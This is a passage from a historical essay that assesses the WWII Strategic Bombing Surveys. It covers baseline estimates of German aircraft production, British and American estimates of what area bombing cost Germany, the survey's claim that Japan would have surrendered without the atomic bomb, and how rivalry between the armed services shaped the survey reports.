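German aircraft production shows how much an assessment depends on the baseline, the output that assessors think there would have been without the bombing. In the original report, the aircraft team put actual production between July 1943 and December 1944 at 53,000 aircraft. They estimated that bombing had prevented another 18,000, of which 14,000 were fighters. Potential output was therefore 71,000, and Germany lost

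18,000 / 71,000 = 25 percent.

The figure for actual production looks sound. German records show the air force accepted 39,807 aircraft in 1944, which leaves about 13,200 for the second half of 1943. So average monthly output rose from about 2,200 to 3,300 while the bombing grew heavier.

Whether Germany gained or lost aircraft depends on what its output is compared with. In 1942, before Allied bombers had hit aircraft plants hard, Germany built 15,596 aircraft, or about 1,300 a month. The team also found that at least half of the industry's capacity was idle before the combined Allied bombing offensive began in 1943.

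| Baseline for July 1943 to December 1944 | Expected aircraft | Actual output compared with baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Output continues at the 1942 rate | 23,400 | 29,600 more |
| Idle capacity doubles the 1942 rate | 46,800 | 6,200 more |
| USSBS estimate of potential output | 71,000 | 18,000 fewer |

Much of the rise in output in early 1944 came from expansion plans that the Germans had made six to nine months earlier, so those plans should be part of the baseline. Someone who used only the top row would wrongly conclude that bombing was good for German industry. But the 71,000 is a judgment about what German managers could have done. The team estimated it by comparing potential capacity with actual results, and conceded that how much higher output would have gone without the attacks was "only a matter for conjecture".

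They attributed about half the loss to the destruction of airframe plants and the rest, 9,000 aircraft, to the inefficiency that followed when the Germans scattered production among small workshops. Yet they also believed that Germany would have lost at least as many aircraft if it had not scattered the industry, so dispersal probably prevented a greater loss.

The size of the increase also depends on the unit. Much of it came from fighters, which are smaller than bombers, and the team noted that output rose less when measured by weight. Wartime intelligence did not provide a reliable baseline. Allied analysts estimated that Germany built 22,440 aircraft in 1944, little more than half the real number, partly because they inferred too much lost production from photographs of damaged factories.

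The aircraft team itself noted that Germany might not have been able to fly the 18,000 aircraft even if they had all left the factories, because it was short of fuel and pilots. Fighter deliveries peaked at 3,375 in September 1944, but synthetic plants produced only 5,000 tons of aviation gasoline that month. Only a minority of these fighters appeared in combat, and the US Strategic Bombing Survey could not find out what had happened to them all. Some may have sat on airfields without fuel or pilots, Allied aircraft may have destroyed others on the ground, and some may have existed only in inflated production figures.

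Germany was short of pilots because of losses in the air battles as well as the lack of fuel. From early 1944 American bombers flew with long-range escort fighters, whose pilots had orders to seek out German fighters instead of staying close to the bombers. These pilots claimed to have shot down more than 1,100 German fighters a month from January to March. The Germans could replace the aircraft but not the experienced pilots. The bombers did only temporary damage to the aircraft industry, but by drawing up the German fighters they helped to destroy the air force it supplied.

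The value of the missing aircraft therefore depends on when they would have arrived. An extra thousand fighters in the winter of 1943–44, when Germany still had fuel, could have shot down many American bombers. Had they arrived in October 1944, most would have been grounded with the others for lack of fuel.

It also depends on what "without the bombing" means. If the Allies had spared the aircraft factories but still bombed the oil plants, Germany would have had more aircraft but no fuel for them. If they had not bombed Germany at all, it would have had plenty of fuel but much less need for fighters, whose production it had expanded partly in response to the raids. The figure of 18,000 is an estimate of lost factory output. It does not describe either case, and it did not justify the team's conversion of lost aircraft into months off the war.

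### A second opinion from the British

The BBSU was much smaller than the USSBS. Ehlers recounts that Air Ministry leaders wanted a detailed assessment, but Churchill would allow only a modest one. By then he had grown uneasy about the bombing of cities, especially after the destruction of Dresden in February 1945. The BBSU's overall report was not published until the 1990s.

The scientific director of the British Bombing Survey Unit was Solly Zuckerman, a zoologist who had become an adviser on bombing during the war. The unit was to assess the Allied air offensive, with particular attention to transport, oil and the economy, according to *British Bombing Survey Unit*, the Zuckerman Archive's catalog of his papers. Zuckerman was hardly a neutral judge of transport bombing, because he had designed the plan to cut off Normandy by bombing railways. That plan eventually led to attacks on 70 major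 French cities, according to the article *Bombing France*.

The plan to attack railways had been controversial from the start. Zuckerman had drawn his conclusions from attacks in Sicily and Italy, and a February 1944 paper in the Zuckerman Archive's *Attack of railway and transportation targets* (1944) raised the concern that officials would apply them to the very different conditions of northwestern Europe. The archive's *Unfavourable comments and counter-comments* (1944) contains criticism of the plan, written a month later by a panel from Britain's Ministry of Economic Warfare and the US embassy's target-planning unit, and replies by railway specialists. After the invasion, Zuckerman argued for extending the attacks to railways in western Germany.

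Zuckerman, the BBSU's scientific director, was therefore judging his own work when the unit assessed railway bombing. The best check on his conclusion is the American survey, whose leaders had less at stake in the plan. They also singled out the loss of transport as what had wrecked the German economy, and the fall in railway loadings supports that conclusion.

Two assessments that agree are more credible if they were made independently, because errors in shared evidence can mislead both. Webster and Frankland noted that American teams had compiled most of the statistics and most of the surveys of particular towns and factories. Both the American and British surveys also relied on Speer, and the BBSU kept dozens of reports of his interrogations.

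### How much production city bombing cost

The two groups used different methods to estimate the effect of area bombing, the British practice of attacking whole cities. The BBSU published its estimates in the Zuckerman Archive's *Report on the effects of strategic air attacks on German towns* (1946). Webster and Frankland list them alongside the American estimates and the wartime figures of R.E.8, a research branch of the Ministry of Home Security. The BBSU gave a figure for each half of 1943, and the table shows the average.

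| Estimate | Share of all production lost, 1943 | Share of armaments lost, 1943 |
|---|---|---|
| R.E.8, wartime | 9% (March–December) | At least as high |
| USSBS | 9% | About 5% |
| BBSU, including iron and steel processing | 7% | 5% |
| BBSU, preferred figures | 5.5% | 2.8% |

The BBSU made two estimates of the loss of armaments. The one that included iron and steel processing matched the American estimate almost exactly. The BBSU preferred the other, which excluded those industries and cut the estimated loss nearly in half. The choice of industries changed the estimate as much as bombing many more cities would have.

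Even so, the postwar estimates agree on the most important point for judging area bombing in 1943, that the loss of armaments was small compared with the growth in German output. Output in the first half of that year was 50 percent higher than in 1942. Webster and Frankland put the loss of armaments at about 5 percent in 1943 and much less in the first half of 1944. The USSBS put the loss across all production at 17 percent in 1944, but most of that came in the second half of the year, when attacks on cities, oil and railways overlapped and nobody could separate their effects.

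R.E.8 was almost right about total production but badly wrong about armaments, and its method explains both results. Analysts measured a city's damaged area from photographs, then used Britain's experience in 1940–41 to estimate the hours of work lost to wrecked factories, absent workers and broken gas, water and electricity supplies. They divided this by the total hours normally worked in the city to get the share of production lost.

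The average did not show which goods Germany had given up. Armaments factories were often on the outskirts, where there was less damage, and the Germans let consumer goods absorb most of the loss. The 58 towns in the British calculations contained only 41 percent of German industry. R.E.8 also suggested that 59 percent of the output of Germany's machine-tool industry might be going to replace bombed machines in the spring of 1944. The real share was probably never above 10 percent, because machines often survived under the rubble.

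Studies of single cities had similar problems. For Hamburg, the USSBS estimated a loss of 1.8 months' production, while R.E.8 had estimated 83 days, or about 2.7 months. Some of the gap arose because only R.E.8 counted house repairs and lost household goods. The American summary also repeated German estimates of 60,000 to 100,000 dead in Hamburg. Webster and Frankland thought the number was nearer 50,000.

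None of these percentages includes the resources that Germany moved into defending and repairing itself. The USSBS estimated that by the end the air war had diverted between 4.3 and 5.45 million people, as follows:

- 1.5 to 2 million whose labor the bombing made unproductive
- 1 to 1.2 million who replaced civilian goods
- 750,000 to 1.2 million construction workers
- 800,000 in air defense on the ground
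- 250,000 casualties

Many of them would have made poor soldiers or armaments workers, and the estimates under some headings are little more than guesses. Still, the diversion may well have mattered more than the direct damage. It is also the hardest part to measure, because the answer depends on what those people would have done instead.

### The Air Staff's objections

Senior RAF officers disliked the BBSU's overall report. Sir Norman Bottomley's *Some comments on the report of the British Bombing Survey Unit*, which he sent to a colleague in February 1947, contains six pages of criticism. Kingston-McLoughry's *Comments on the BBSU overall report* lists errors and suggests corrections. Zuckerman wrote his own views on copies of Bottomley's comments and those of another critic, Ralph Cochrane, who had commanded a bomber group during the war.

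In *Comments on the BBSU overall report*, Cochrane (1947) objected to wording he thought unjustified. On substance, he raised the question of whether the attacks could have begun earlier and the suggestion that bombing cities had led the RAF to neglect precision bombing.

Both points depend on what the bombers could do at the time, which changed quickly. For 1943, the evidence favors the RAF. Webster and Frankland doubted that Bomber Command could have achieved decisive results with selective attacks that year, even with its whole effort, and except for small specialist units it could not yet hit precise targets at night. The case is weaker for 1944. The US Strategic Bombing Survey judged that the bomber force had been strong enough to attack German oil several months before the main attacks, which came after D-Day. The delay was partly because the bombers were preparing for the invasion,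 and much of that work was bombing railways in France. A supporter of attacking oil could therefore blame Zuckerman's plan for the delay as easily as Zuckerman could blame the bombing of cities.

### Later historians and the German war economy

Most of what the surveyors concluded about bombing before mid-1944 depended on the idea that the German economy had a lot of slack. The historian Adam Tooze calls this undermobilization a myth in *The Wages of Destruction* (2006). By 1943, on his account, Germany was short of steel and weapons parts, so damage to the Ruhr, its center of heavy industry, did serious harm. The raids there that spring and summer cut steel output by 400,000 tons, and armaments production stopped growing for the rest of the year. Tooze concluded that Bomber Command had "stopped Speer's armaments miracle in its tracks". Ehlers uses Tooze's book to argue that both surveys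 underrated the RAF.

The British official historians, Webster and Frankland, had noticed the same pause. They reported that total production in Germany did not rise in the second half of 1943, but they attributed this only partly to the battle over the Ruhr and thought other causes mattered more. They estimated that the Ruhr and the neighboring Rhineland lost between one and one and a half months' production. Speer said in June 1943 that the attacks had delayed his plans for expansion by about a month. Tooze attributes most of the missing growth to bombing. The disagreement is therefore more about how fast output would have grown without the raids than about what happened to it, which is the baseline problem again.

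The disagreement over slack may also be partly about different kinds of capacity. The USSBS found many idle machines, while Tooze's evidence concerns steel and components. A factory running a single shift can have spare lathes and still be unable to make another tank because it has no steel. The surveyors were right that bombing a machine shop achieved little while other machines stood idle, but they were too quick to infer that the whole economy had spare capacity. Their best evidence of slack also comes from 1940 and 1941, while Tooze's claim about the effect of the raids concerns 1943, after Germany had spent two years drawing its reserves into the war.

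Richard Overy, another historian of the German war economy, estimated a much larger loss of production than the USSBS did. Citing him, Ehlers writes that Germany could have built another 55,000 aircraft and 30,000 tanks if bombing had not limited production. Ehlers also says that Germany made 31 percent fewer aircraft than it otherwise would have. The two aircraft figures cannot refer to the same period. If 55,000 aircraft were 31 percent of potential output, Germany must have built about 122,000, more than twice as many as it did in the 18 months the USSBS examined. A 31 percent loss in 1944 alone would mean about 18,000 missing aircraft, close to the American estimate. The 55,000 must cover a longer period or assume a higher baseline, and it is even less clear who would have flown that many extra aircraft.

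Some of Ehlers's evidence comes from records of where aircraft and guns were stationed, so it does not require a guess about potential output. In the summer of 1942 the German air force had 60 percent of its strength in the east, but by January 1944 only 17 percent of its fighters were there. By early 1943 about 11,000 of its 15,000 anti-aircraft guns were in Germany itself. These deployments left the German army with fewer aircraft and guns to support it. Bomber Command's attacks on cities were only part of the reason fighters left Russia, since the American daylight raids also drew them home. Ehlers also concedes that many of the gun crews were too old or too young for the front.

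Phillips O'Brien takes this argument furthest in *How the War Was Won* (2015). He holds that air and sea power did most to defeat Germany and Japan, because they destroyed equipment before it reached the battlefield or prevented factories from making it. He argues that historians who count tanks lost in famous land battles miss most of the war. That criticism is fair, but historians can't count equipment that was never built, so his case depends more on baseline estimates of what would have been built without the attacks than the case for land battles does.

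These historians generally give the bombing before mid-1944 more credit than the early surveys did, but they do not say that bombing won the war alone. Ehlers's dissertation on air intelligence, *BDA* (2005), describes the campaigns against French railways, German oil and German transport as "of decisive importance for Allied victory". It quotes Overy's judgment that the air offensive was "one of the decisive elements" in that victory, and explains that bombing worked because the Allies combined it with land and sea power. The evidence for Germany supports the claims that air superiority was probably necessary for the invasion and that the attacks on oil and transport hastened the final defeat, though neither survey could establish by how many months.

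## The claim that Japan would have surrendered without the atomic bomb

In Germany the American surveyors had estimated how much production the bombing cost the enemy. In Japan they went further and put a date on a surrender that never happened. In the United States Strategic Bombing Survey's *Summary Report (Pacific War)* (1946), dated 1 July, they wrote that Japan would "certainly" have surrendered before 31 December 1945, and "in all probability" before 1 November. In their opinion it would have done so even if:

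- the United States had not dropped the atomic bombs,
- the Soviet Union had not entered the war, and
- nobody had planned or contemplated an invasion.

The first American landing, on the southern island of Kyushu, was planned for 1 November 1945. Japan announced its surrender on 15 August, nine days after the bombing of Hiroshima and six days after the bombing of Nagasaki and the Soviet attack.

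The claim is a counterfactual that reads like a pair of forecasts. "Certainly" means a probability of 1, and "in all probability" presumably means about 0.9. The surveyors made these forecasts almost a year after the war ended, about conditions that never held, so nobody can check whether they were right.

*Japan's Struggle to End the War* (1946), a companion report by the United States Strategic Bombing Survey, ends with the same sentence and gives more of the reasoning. In it, the surveyors also wrote that the bombs "did foreshorten the war". They held that the bombs brought victory sooner but were not necessary for it. By their own dates, the bombs shortened the war by at most 20 weeks and probably by no more than 11.

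### Nitze's railway plan

Paul Nitze, a director of the survey in Germany, had worked on the idea of an early Japanese surrender before Hiroshima and before the survey collected its evidence in Japan. In the early summer of 1945 General Henry Arnold, head of the Army Air Forces, called several directors back to Washington to check the target plans for Japan against what they had learned in Europe. Nitze wrote an alternative plan. In a 1975 interview with Richard McKinzie, published as *Oral History Interview with Paul H. Nitze* (1990), he recalled that he was still drafting it on 4 July.

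By then American submarines, aircraft and mines had sunk most of Japan's merchant ships, so coal that used to travel by sea had to go by rail. Japan had few main lines, and they ran through mountains over vulnerable bridges. If bombers cut them, the country would be split into isolated regions, and burning more cities would be pointless.

The United States Strategic Bombing Survey later estimated that 650 B-29 sorties in clear weather, carrying 5,200 tons of bombs, would have divided Japan into five zones by cutting the rail ferry to Hokkaido, the tunnels to Kyushu, and 19 bridges and other weak points. Keeping the lines shut would have taken 7,800 tons a month. With guided Azon bombs, the Survey thought a sixth of the force, or about 110 sorties, would have been enough. For comparison, American bombers aimed 104,000 tons at 66 Japanese cities.

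Some of this is plausible, since carrier aircraft sank or damaged all twelve of the Hokkaido ferries in July 1945. The monthly figure is shakier because it assumes the Japanese would have been slow to make repairs, and the Germans had shown at the Leuna oil plant how quickly a determined workforce could restart a target. Bombers had barely touched Japan's railways before the war ended, so nobody knows whether the figure was right. In any case, 5,200 tons is an estimate of what it would take to stop the trains, and it can't be used to predict when a government would surrender.

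Nitze thought he had given a date at the time. Fred Searls, a geologist and fellow director, asked him how long Japan could hold out under the plan. Nitze told McKinzie that the directors had talked about the end of the year, but that he had "probably said" March 1946. Searls took the plan to James Byrnes, who took it to President Truman, who asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Navy Secretary James Forrestal worried that the United States had some eleven million men committed to the Pacific and could neither leave them idle for months nor send them home when the plan might fail. The Joint Chiefs turned the plan down. Nitze thought that General George Marshall and Admiral Ernest King had concluded from the war in Europe that you have to capture the enemy's capital. He later searched for the telegrams and found none, so this account depends on 30-year-old memories.

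If Nitze remembered correctly, he estimated before Hiroshima that Japan would surrender in March 1946. A year later, the report he helped to write said Japan would "certainly" have surrendered three months before that date. In between, he had learned that Japan's leaders were capable of surrendering at all, but they did so after exactly the shocks that the counterfactual removes. Air & Space Forces Magazine traces the report's conclusion directly to the rejected plan and says the survey team had "no data to prove it". That is too harsh, since the team collected a great deal of data, but little of it bears on when Japan would have surrendered.

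### What the surveyors found in Japan

Truman asked the survey to explain why Japan had surrendered and why it had not done so earlier. Most of the directors who had worked in Germany did not want to continue, and Nitze took charge of much of the work. His teams questioned more than 700 officials. Other staff interviewed a cross-section of Japanese civilians about their morale during the war.

| When | Share who thought Japan was losing or could not win |
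|---|---|
| June 1944 | about 2% |
| December 1944 | 10% |
| March 1945 | 19% |
| June 1945 | 46% |
| Just before the surrender | 68% |

More than half of the people who had lost hope of victory gave air attacks other than the atomic bombs as the main cause, and a third gave military defeats. At most about a sixth gave any other cause, including the atomic bombs. Some 64 percent said that before the surrender they had come to feel personally unable to go on.

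The respondents already knew that Japan had lost, and they were telling their occupiers what they remembered believing up to a year and a half earlier. Their answers probably overstate how common early doubts were. Even if every figure is right, civilian despair did not decide whether Japan would surrender. The surveyors thought that most Japanese "would have passively faced death" had the Emperor ordered it, and that the country's rulers treated public opinion as one minor consideration among many.

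The decision to surrender rested mainly with the six members of the Supreme War Direction Council, an inner cabinet that worked by unanimity. On 26 July the Allies set out their terms in the Potsdam Declaration. The prime minister, foreign minister and navy minister were willing to accept it if the Emperor kept his position. The army minister and the two chiefs of staff also wanted Japan to avoid occupation, disarm its own forces and try its own war criminals. The council was still split three to three on 9 August, after Hiroshima and the Soviet declaration of war. Late that night Prime Minister Kantaro Suzuki asked Emperor Hirohito to decide, and he chose to accept.

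The best case for an early surrender starts from that night. The surveyors argued that the bombs "changed no votes" in the council. Hirohito had told its members in June that they needed a plan to end the war at once, and Suzuki had taken office in April with that purpose. After Potsdam the council disagreed only about the terms for ending the war. On this view Japan mainly needed an occasion to surrender, and blockade and bombing would soon have supplied one. The Allies had sunk 88 percent of Japan's merchant shipping. In July industrial output was about 40 percent of its 1944 peak, and the average person was getting about 1,680 calories a day. The surveyors also estimated that 220 B-29s with 2,100 tons of ordinary bombs could have done the same damage to Hiroshima as the atomic bomb. American aircraft dropped about 20 times that tonnage in July alone, and planners meant to reach 115,000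 tons a month.

The argument is weaker on how soon Japan would have surrendered. Hirohito intervened in June, but seven weeks of heavy bombing followed without a surrender. The atomic bombs may not have changed any votes, but the surveyors wrote that Suzuki used the fear of more of them to bring the Emperor into the decision. They also held that Soviet entry into the war did not materially hasten the surrender, yet by their own account Suzuki decided to accept the Allied terms within hours of hearing about it. If neither event had happened, the council would probably have kept waiting for an answer from Moscow, which it had asked to mediate.

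### The objections of Newman and Bernstein

The surveyors wrote that the testimony of surviving Japanese leaders supported their conclusion. Robert Newman checked the interrogations. According to Robert Maddox's review of Newman's book *Enola Gay and the Court of History*, published in American Heritage as *Hiroshima Re-reconsidered* (2025), Newman found that, with one questionable exception, the officials had said Japan would have fought to the bitter end. Newman concluded that Nitze had shaped the results to fit a belief in conventional bombing.

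The first part of this charge is the more serious, and the survey's text partly supports it. The final section of *Japan's Struggle to End the War* uses testimony to show who wanted peace and when, but it quotes no witness who thought that Japan would have surrendered by a particular date. Readers would naturally assume that the witnesses had endorsed the dates as well as the account of who wanted peace.

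Nitze's motives are harder to judge. Like Solly Zuckerman, who assessed his own railway plan in Europe, Nitze was reporting on an idea he had championed, and his superiors had rejected it. He may simply have believed his conclusion. Maddox is not a neutral reviewer either, because he wrote a book against the historians who criticize the bombing.

Newman's finding does not prove that Japan would have fought on. The officials were answering a hypothetical question in a defeated and occupied country, while the Allies were preparing war crimes trials. A general had reason to say that his army would never have surrendered. A politician who had helped to arrange the surrender might well prefer to say that the bomb left no choice. The surveyors also did not interview some of the most important witnesses. General Korechika Anami, the army minister who held out to the end, had killed himself, and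 Shigenori Togo, the foreign minister, was awaiting trial and could not be questioned. The surveyors decided that interviewing Hirohito "would not have been productive", and said that none of these people would have changed the general picture. Yet what Japan would have done without the bombs depends on whether Hirohito would still have overruled Anami, and when.

Barton Bernstein, a historian at Stanford, objects to using economic facts to date a surrender. *Interpreting Atomic Bomb History* (Bernstein, 2023) replies to Edward Fuller, who had used statistics on oil, aircraft and shipping to argue that the bombing was unnecessary. Bernstein cites another of the survey's reports, in which the surveyors wrote that defeat is a military event but that recognizing it "is a political act". Leaders may deny the facts, or care more about keeping power and avoiding disgrace than about how many of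 their people die.

Even the economic facts are uncertain. According to Bernstein, the survey's figures suggest that Japan had about 1.16 million barrels of aviation gasoline on 1 July 1945, but investigators could locate only 316,000. Japan had used about 200,000 barrels a month during the battle for Okinawa. At that rate, the larger stock would have lasted almost until Christmas and the smaller one until the middle of August. A historian would also need to know which figure Japan's leaders believed and whether it mattered to them.

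Bernstein thinks that softer surrender terms and Soviet entry, on top of the blockade and conventional bombing, might well have ended the war before November without the atomic bomb. This is much easier to defend than the survey's claim that Japan would have surrendered even without Soviet entry or a change in terms. He also warns against relying on what American commanders said after the war, when most had reason to credit their own service. He found no good evidence that any of the seven best-known military critics of the bomb's use had opposed it before Hiroshima. Nitze's recollections deserve the same caution.

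The bombs could have mattered even if Japan would have surrendered by November without them. Bernstein cites Newman's estimate of about 100,000 deaths a week, many of them among civilians elsewhere in Asia. At that rate, eleven more weeks of war would have killed about 1.1 million people.

### What the wartime records add

Historians now have better evidence than the interrogations. During the war, American codebreakers read Japan's diplomatic and military messages, and the US government has released large amounts of this material since the 1970s. Many Japanese officials burned their papers before the occupation, not knowing that the Americans had copies of their cables.

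In *Ending the Asia-Pacific War*, the historian Richard Frank argues from these records that the Japanese government was not close to accepting the Allied terms in July. In June an imperial conference had approved Ketsu Go, a plan to inflict such heavy losses on the first American landing that Washington would negotiate. By August the army had 14 divisions on Kyushu, while American planners had originally expected six there on the day of the landing. In mid-July Naotake Sato, the ambassador in Moscow, told Togo that the best Japan could hope for was unconditional surrender with the Imperial House preserved, and Togo rejected even that.

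This seems to conflict with what Prince Fumimaro Konoye told the surveyors. Konoye, a former prime minister, was to have gone to Moscow as a special envoy, and he said that on 12 July the Emperor had secretly instructed him to accept any terms he could get. Both accounts may be true, since Togo may have known nothing of a secret instruction. But Konoye gave his account after the defeat, whereas the cables date from July 1945.

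Frank's evidence also supports part of the survey's case. Staff papers for the June conference forecast a catastrophic food shortage in the coming year, and a vice army minister admitted that Japan had too little food to fight for more than a year. Ketsu Go depended on the Americans landing. If they had stayed offshore, Japan's generals would have had no strategy left, though they might not have realized it until spring.

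American commanders at the time were far less confident that Japan would surrender than the surveyors later were. The Joint Chiefs noted that no Japanese government had ever surrendered to a foreign power, and that no Japanese unit had surrendered during the Pacific war. They doubted that Japan's armed forces would obey even if the government gave in. Frank argues in *Ending the Pacific War* (Foreign Policy Research Institute, 2009) that the war therefore had no predictable end point.

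Since then, historians have argued mainly about whether the atomic bombs or the Soviet attack did more to bring about Japan's surrender. In *The Atomic Bombs and the Soviet Invasion*, Tsuyoshi Hasegawa contends that the Soviet attack influenced the decision more than Hiroshima did, while Frank and Sadao Asada give more weight to the bomb. If Hasegawa is right, Japan might have surrendered in August without the atomic bombs. That would not support the survey's claim that Japan would also have surrendered without the Soviet attack.

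### How later writers used the sentence

The British physicist P. M. S. Blackett was among the first to use the conclusion to argue that the bombing had a political motive. *The Decision to Use the Bomb*, a review of the historical debate, lists his *Military and Political Consequences of Atomic Energy* (1948) among the early dissents. Blackett reasoned that if Japan was going to surrender before the planned landing, the Americans had no military need to hurry in early August. He attributed the hurry to the approaching Soviet entry into the war, and regarded the bombing more as the start of the diplomatic cold war with Russia than as the end of the war with Japan. Gar Alperovitz developed a similar argument in *Atomic Diplomacy* (1965).

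Blackett's argument is about what American leaders believed in August 1945, but the survey's opinion is about what Japan would have done, and the report came out in July 1946. His inference therefore also needs evidence that those leaders had already reached the survey's conclusion. Bernstein found that Truman and his advisers were surprised and unprepared when Japan offered to surrender on 10 August, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they had expected a surrender all along.

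The conclusion lost its qualifications as people repeated it. A textbook publisher's introduction to the document, headed U.S. Strategic Bombing Survey (1946), tells students that the surveyors found the bombs "unnecessary" because Japan would have surrendered in the fall of 1945 without them. The introduction omits the surveyors' distinction between the two dates and their statement that the bombs had shortened the war. In 1994 the argument reached the Smithsonian's planned exhibition of the *Enola Gay*, the aircraft that bombed Hiroshima.

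Defenders of the bombing have also quoted selectively. Air & Space Forces Magazine cites Nitze's 1975 remark that Truman "made the only possible decision", and adds that the remark came too late to undo the damage. But Nitze was comparing the bombs with an invasion, for which he remembered an estimate of 500,000 casualties. He then told McKinzie that if the Joint Chiefs had offered to wait, with a high probability of surrender, Truman "might well have made the other decision". Nitze had not given up his own plan, but he thought Truman had never really had it as an option.

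### A probability in place of "certainly"

The records show when the council met and how it split, how much shipping Japan had lost, and what Togo told his ambassador. According to Stars and Stripes, even historians in opposing camps agree that Japan's leaders knew by the summer of 1945 that they could not win. But no document can show when Hirohito would have overruled the army without the bombs or the Soviet attack, or whether the army would have obeyed him, so historians can only estimate probabilities.

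The months before Hiroshima allow a crude estimate of the monthly chance that Japan would have surrendered without the bomb. The council began discussing how to end the war in early May 1945, and three months later, on the eve of Hiroshima, it had still not agreed to surrender. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule, commonly used to estimate a chance from such a short record, adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure. No surrenders in three months then becomes one in five, or a 20 percent chance of surrender each month. The table shows what different monthly chances imply, counting from the middle of August.

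| Chance of surrender each month | By 1 November | By 31 December |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 43% | 63% |
| 30% | 59% | 80% |
| 40% | 72% | 90% |
| 50% | 82% | 96% |

The monthly chance of surrender would have risen as food ran out and the bombing of the railways began, so 20 percent is probably too low for the autumn. But even an "almost certain" surrender by the end of the year requires a chance of about 50 percent a month. If the monthly chance had been that high since May, the probability that Japan was still at war when the first atomic bomb fell would have been only one in eight.

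Monthly chances of surrender between 20 and 40 percent seem reasonable, and they imply a probability of roughly 0.6 to 0.9 that Japan would have surrendered by the end of December and 0.4 to 0.7 that it would have done so by 1 November. A careful surveyor could have written "probably" for the first date and "perhaps" for the second. A forecaster who believed the probability was 0.75 but announced 1 would expect a worse Brier score, 0.25 instead of 0.19. The surveyors faced no such penalty for overconfidence because their claim was about a war without the atomic bomb, which never took place, so it could not be scored.

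## How service rivalry shaped the surveys and their use

The surveyors who wrote that Japan would "certainly" have surrendered risked nothing by being too confident, but the armed services had a large stake in their conclusions. Sponsor bias occurs when an assessment is distorted because the body that pays for, staffs or supplies it gains from a particular answer. The US Army Air Forces (AAF), then still part of the army, proposed the USSBS, planned it and lent it officers. AAF leaders wanted a separate service with its own budget and, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, based their case on what their strategic bombers had achieved in the war.

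### Who chose the questions

The airmen had a bad experience with independent experts shortly before they proposed the survey. General Arnold had consulted a committee of historians about the bombing of Germany. Gentile recounts that in January 1944 they told him Germany would not surrender without a land invasion. In his covering letter to President Roosevelt, Arnold wrote that surrender would come when Germany could no longer resist on the ground "or" prevent the destruction of its cities and industries from the air. His "or" made bombing an alternative to the invasion the historians thought necessary. The USSBS later recruited no historians apart from the officer who chronicled its work.

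AAF staff officers proposed the survey in late March 1944. General Laurence Kuter, the AAF's chief planner, wrote the next month that the survey's report might well determine "our entire future air policy". He asked other AAF offices which questions the survey should answer. American target planners in London replied that it might eventually help show whether the country had been right to spend so much on air power, but advised treating that as secondary to measuring damage to the German economy. Major Thomas Upton, who was helping plan the survey, wanted it to judge how important bombing had been to the war as a whole. His superior, Colonel Theodore Koenig, preferred "an intensive survey of bombing effects".

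Koenig's version largely prevailed. In its formal letter of November 1944, the War Department asked about the importance of air power as an instrument of strategy, but most of the survey's divisions studied damage to particular industries. No division was responsible for assessing whether the army or navy could have achieved more with the same money.

The airmen wanted a well-known civilian as chairman so that the public would trust the results. They first sought James Conant, the president of Harvard. Franklin D'Olier, who became chairman, was fifteenth on their list. Colonel Guido Perera, a Boston lawyer in uniform, recommended many of the directors, most of whom he already knew. Perera had sat on the committee that recommended German ball-bearing and aircraft plants as targets, so he was helping to select the people who would evaluate his own committee's recommendations.

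The AAF also supplied information. New staff attended lectures in London on the American theory of bombing. In May 1945 an Eighth Air Force intelligence officer sent the surveyors a memorandum that quoted the Allied directive for the bomber offensive but left out the clause that made German morale a target. Gentile thinks the omission was probably meant to confirm the American view that bombers should attack an enemy's capacity to make war.

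### Gentile's charge and Meilinger's reply

Gentile concludes that a truly impartial evaluation "was never really a possibility". Without accusing the directors of falsifying anything, he argues that they adopted the airmen's idea of what bombing was for and asked only how well the bombers had achieved it. They studied morale, for example, mainly to learn whether unhappy workers produced fewer weapons. George Ball, one of the directors, later called Speer's warning about further raids like those on Hamburg "curious", and the surveyors did not pursue it.

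In his review of Gentile, Meilinger rejected the charge of bias. Most of the directors had little or no earlier connection with aviation, and he found it hard to imagine anyone manipulating men like Ball and John Kenneth Galbraith. Arnold had told them to be objective. Meilinger also quoted D'Olier's remark that the airmen had never shown "the slightest inclination to interfere with us".

Meilinger and Gentile are mostly discussing different things. Pressure on findings means someone pushes an assessor to change an answer. Bias in the choice of questions needs no pressure, because honest assessors can correctly answer every question they are given without addressing the one that would embarrass the sponsor. Meilinger's evidence is about pressure, and Gentile himself calls D'Olier's remark "naively correct".

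But d'Olier made the remark on 1 April 1945, before anyone had drafted the main conclusions. The real test of the survey's independence came that September, when Galbraith and Ball demanded a new version of the overall report drafted by the survey's secretary, Judge Charles Cabot. Galbraith thought the draft gave the AAF too much credit and ignored its failures. Ball complained that it repeated the views of people with "a vested interest" in vindicating parts of the air offensive. Cabot, Perera and General Orvil Anderson, the AAF officer who ran the Military Analysis Division, defended it.

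Galbraith largely won, and wrote most of the published version. It included several findings the airmen must have disliked, such as the failure of the ball-bearing raids that Perera's committee had recommended. In American Heritage's *Bombs Away* (2024), Galbraith recalled that the great raids on Hamburg had even eased the city's labor shortage, because waiters and bank clerks whose workplaces had burned down could work in the shipyards. Anderson seems to have influenced the text too, since Gentile credits him with its favorable remarks on the "decisiveness" of air power and on its future.

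Meilinger is mostly right about pressure on the survey of Germany. Some people inside it pushed for a kinder report, and the outsiders mostly resisted them. Gentile has stronger evidence on the choice of questions, because it comes from memoranda that the planners wrote before the work began. But his evidence does not show how much different questions would have changed the answers. Judging morale by factory output may even have made British bombing look worse than it was. The survey's count of Germany's oil losses is still good evidence, but the survey is a poor guide to whether the United States should have built so many bombers, because the planners had put that question aside.

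### The navy gets a say

In August 1945 President Truman asked the surveyors to study "all types of air attack" on Japan and to report to the navy as well as the army. The survey therefore covered the navy's carrier aircraft and gained a Naval Analysis Division, headed by Rear Admiral Ralph Ofstie. Ofstie and Anderson had been on opposite sides of the argument over independent air power for 20 years. In 1925 Ofstie, then a lieutenant, told a presidential board that air power existed only in conjunction with other forces. A month later Anderson, also a lieutenant, testified in favor of an independent air force at the court-martial of Billy Mitchell, its most outspoken advocate.

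Each division could comment on the other's drafts, and McMullen (2001) reproduces some of the comments in *The United States Strategic Bombing Survey and Air Force Doctrine*. Ofstie's notes on a history of the Fifth Air Force include "Childish" and "Utter Nonsense". Anderson's staff called a paragraph in the navy's account of the Philippines "neither realistic nor factual".

Paul Nitze, who wrote the summary report on the Pacific, complained of pressure from all sides. By comparing his drafts from March 1946 with the version published in July, Gentile found several changes that helped the airmen:

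- A draft said that high-level bombing of moving ships had been inaccurate and disappointing. The published report omitted this criticism.
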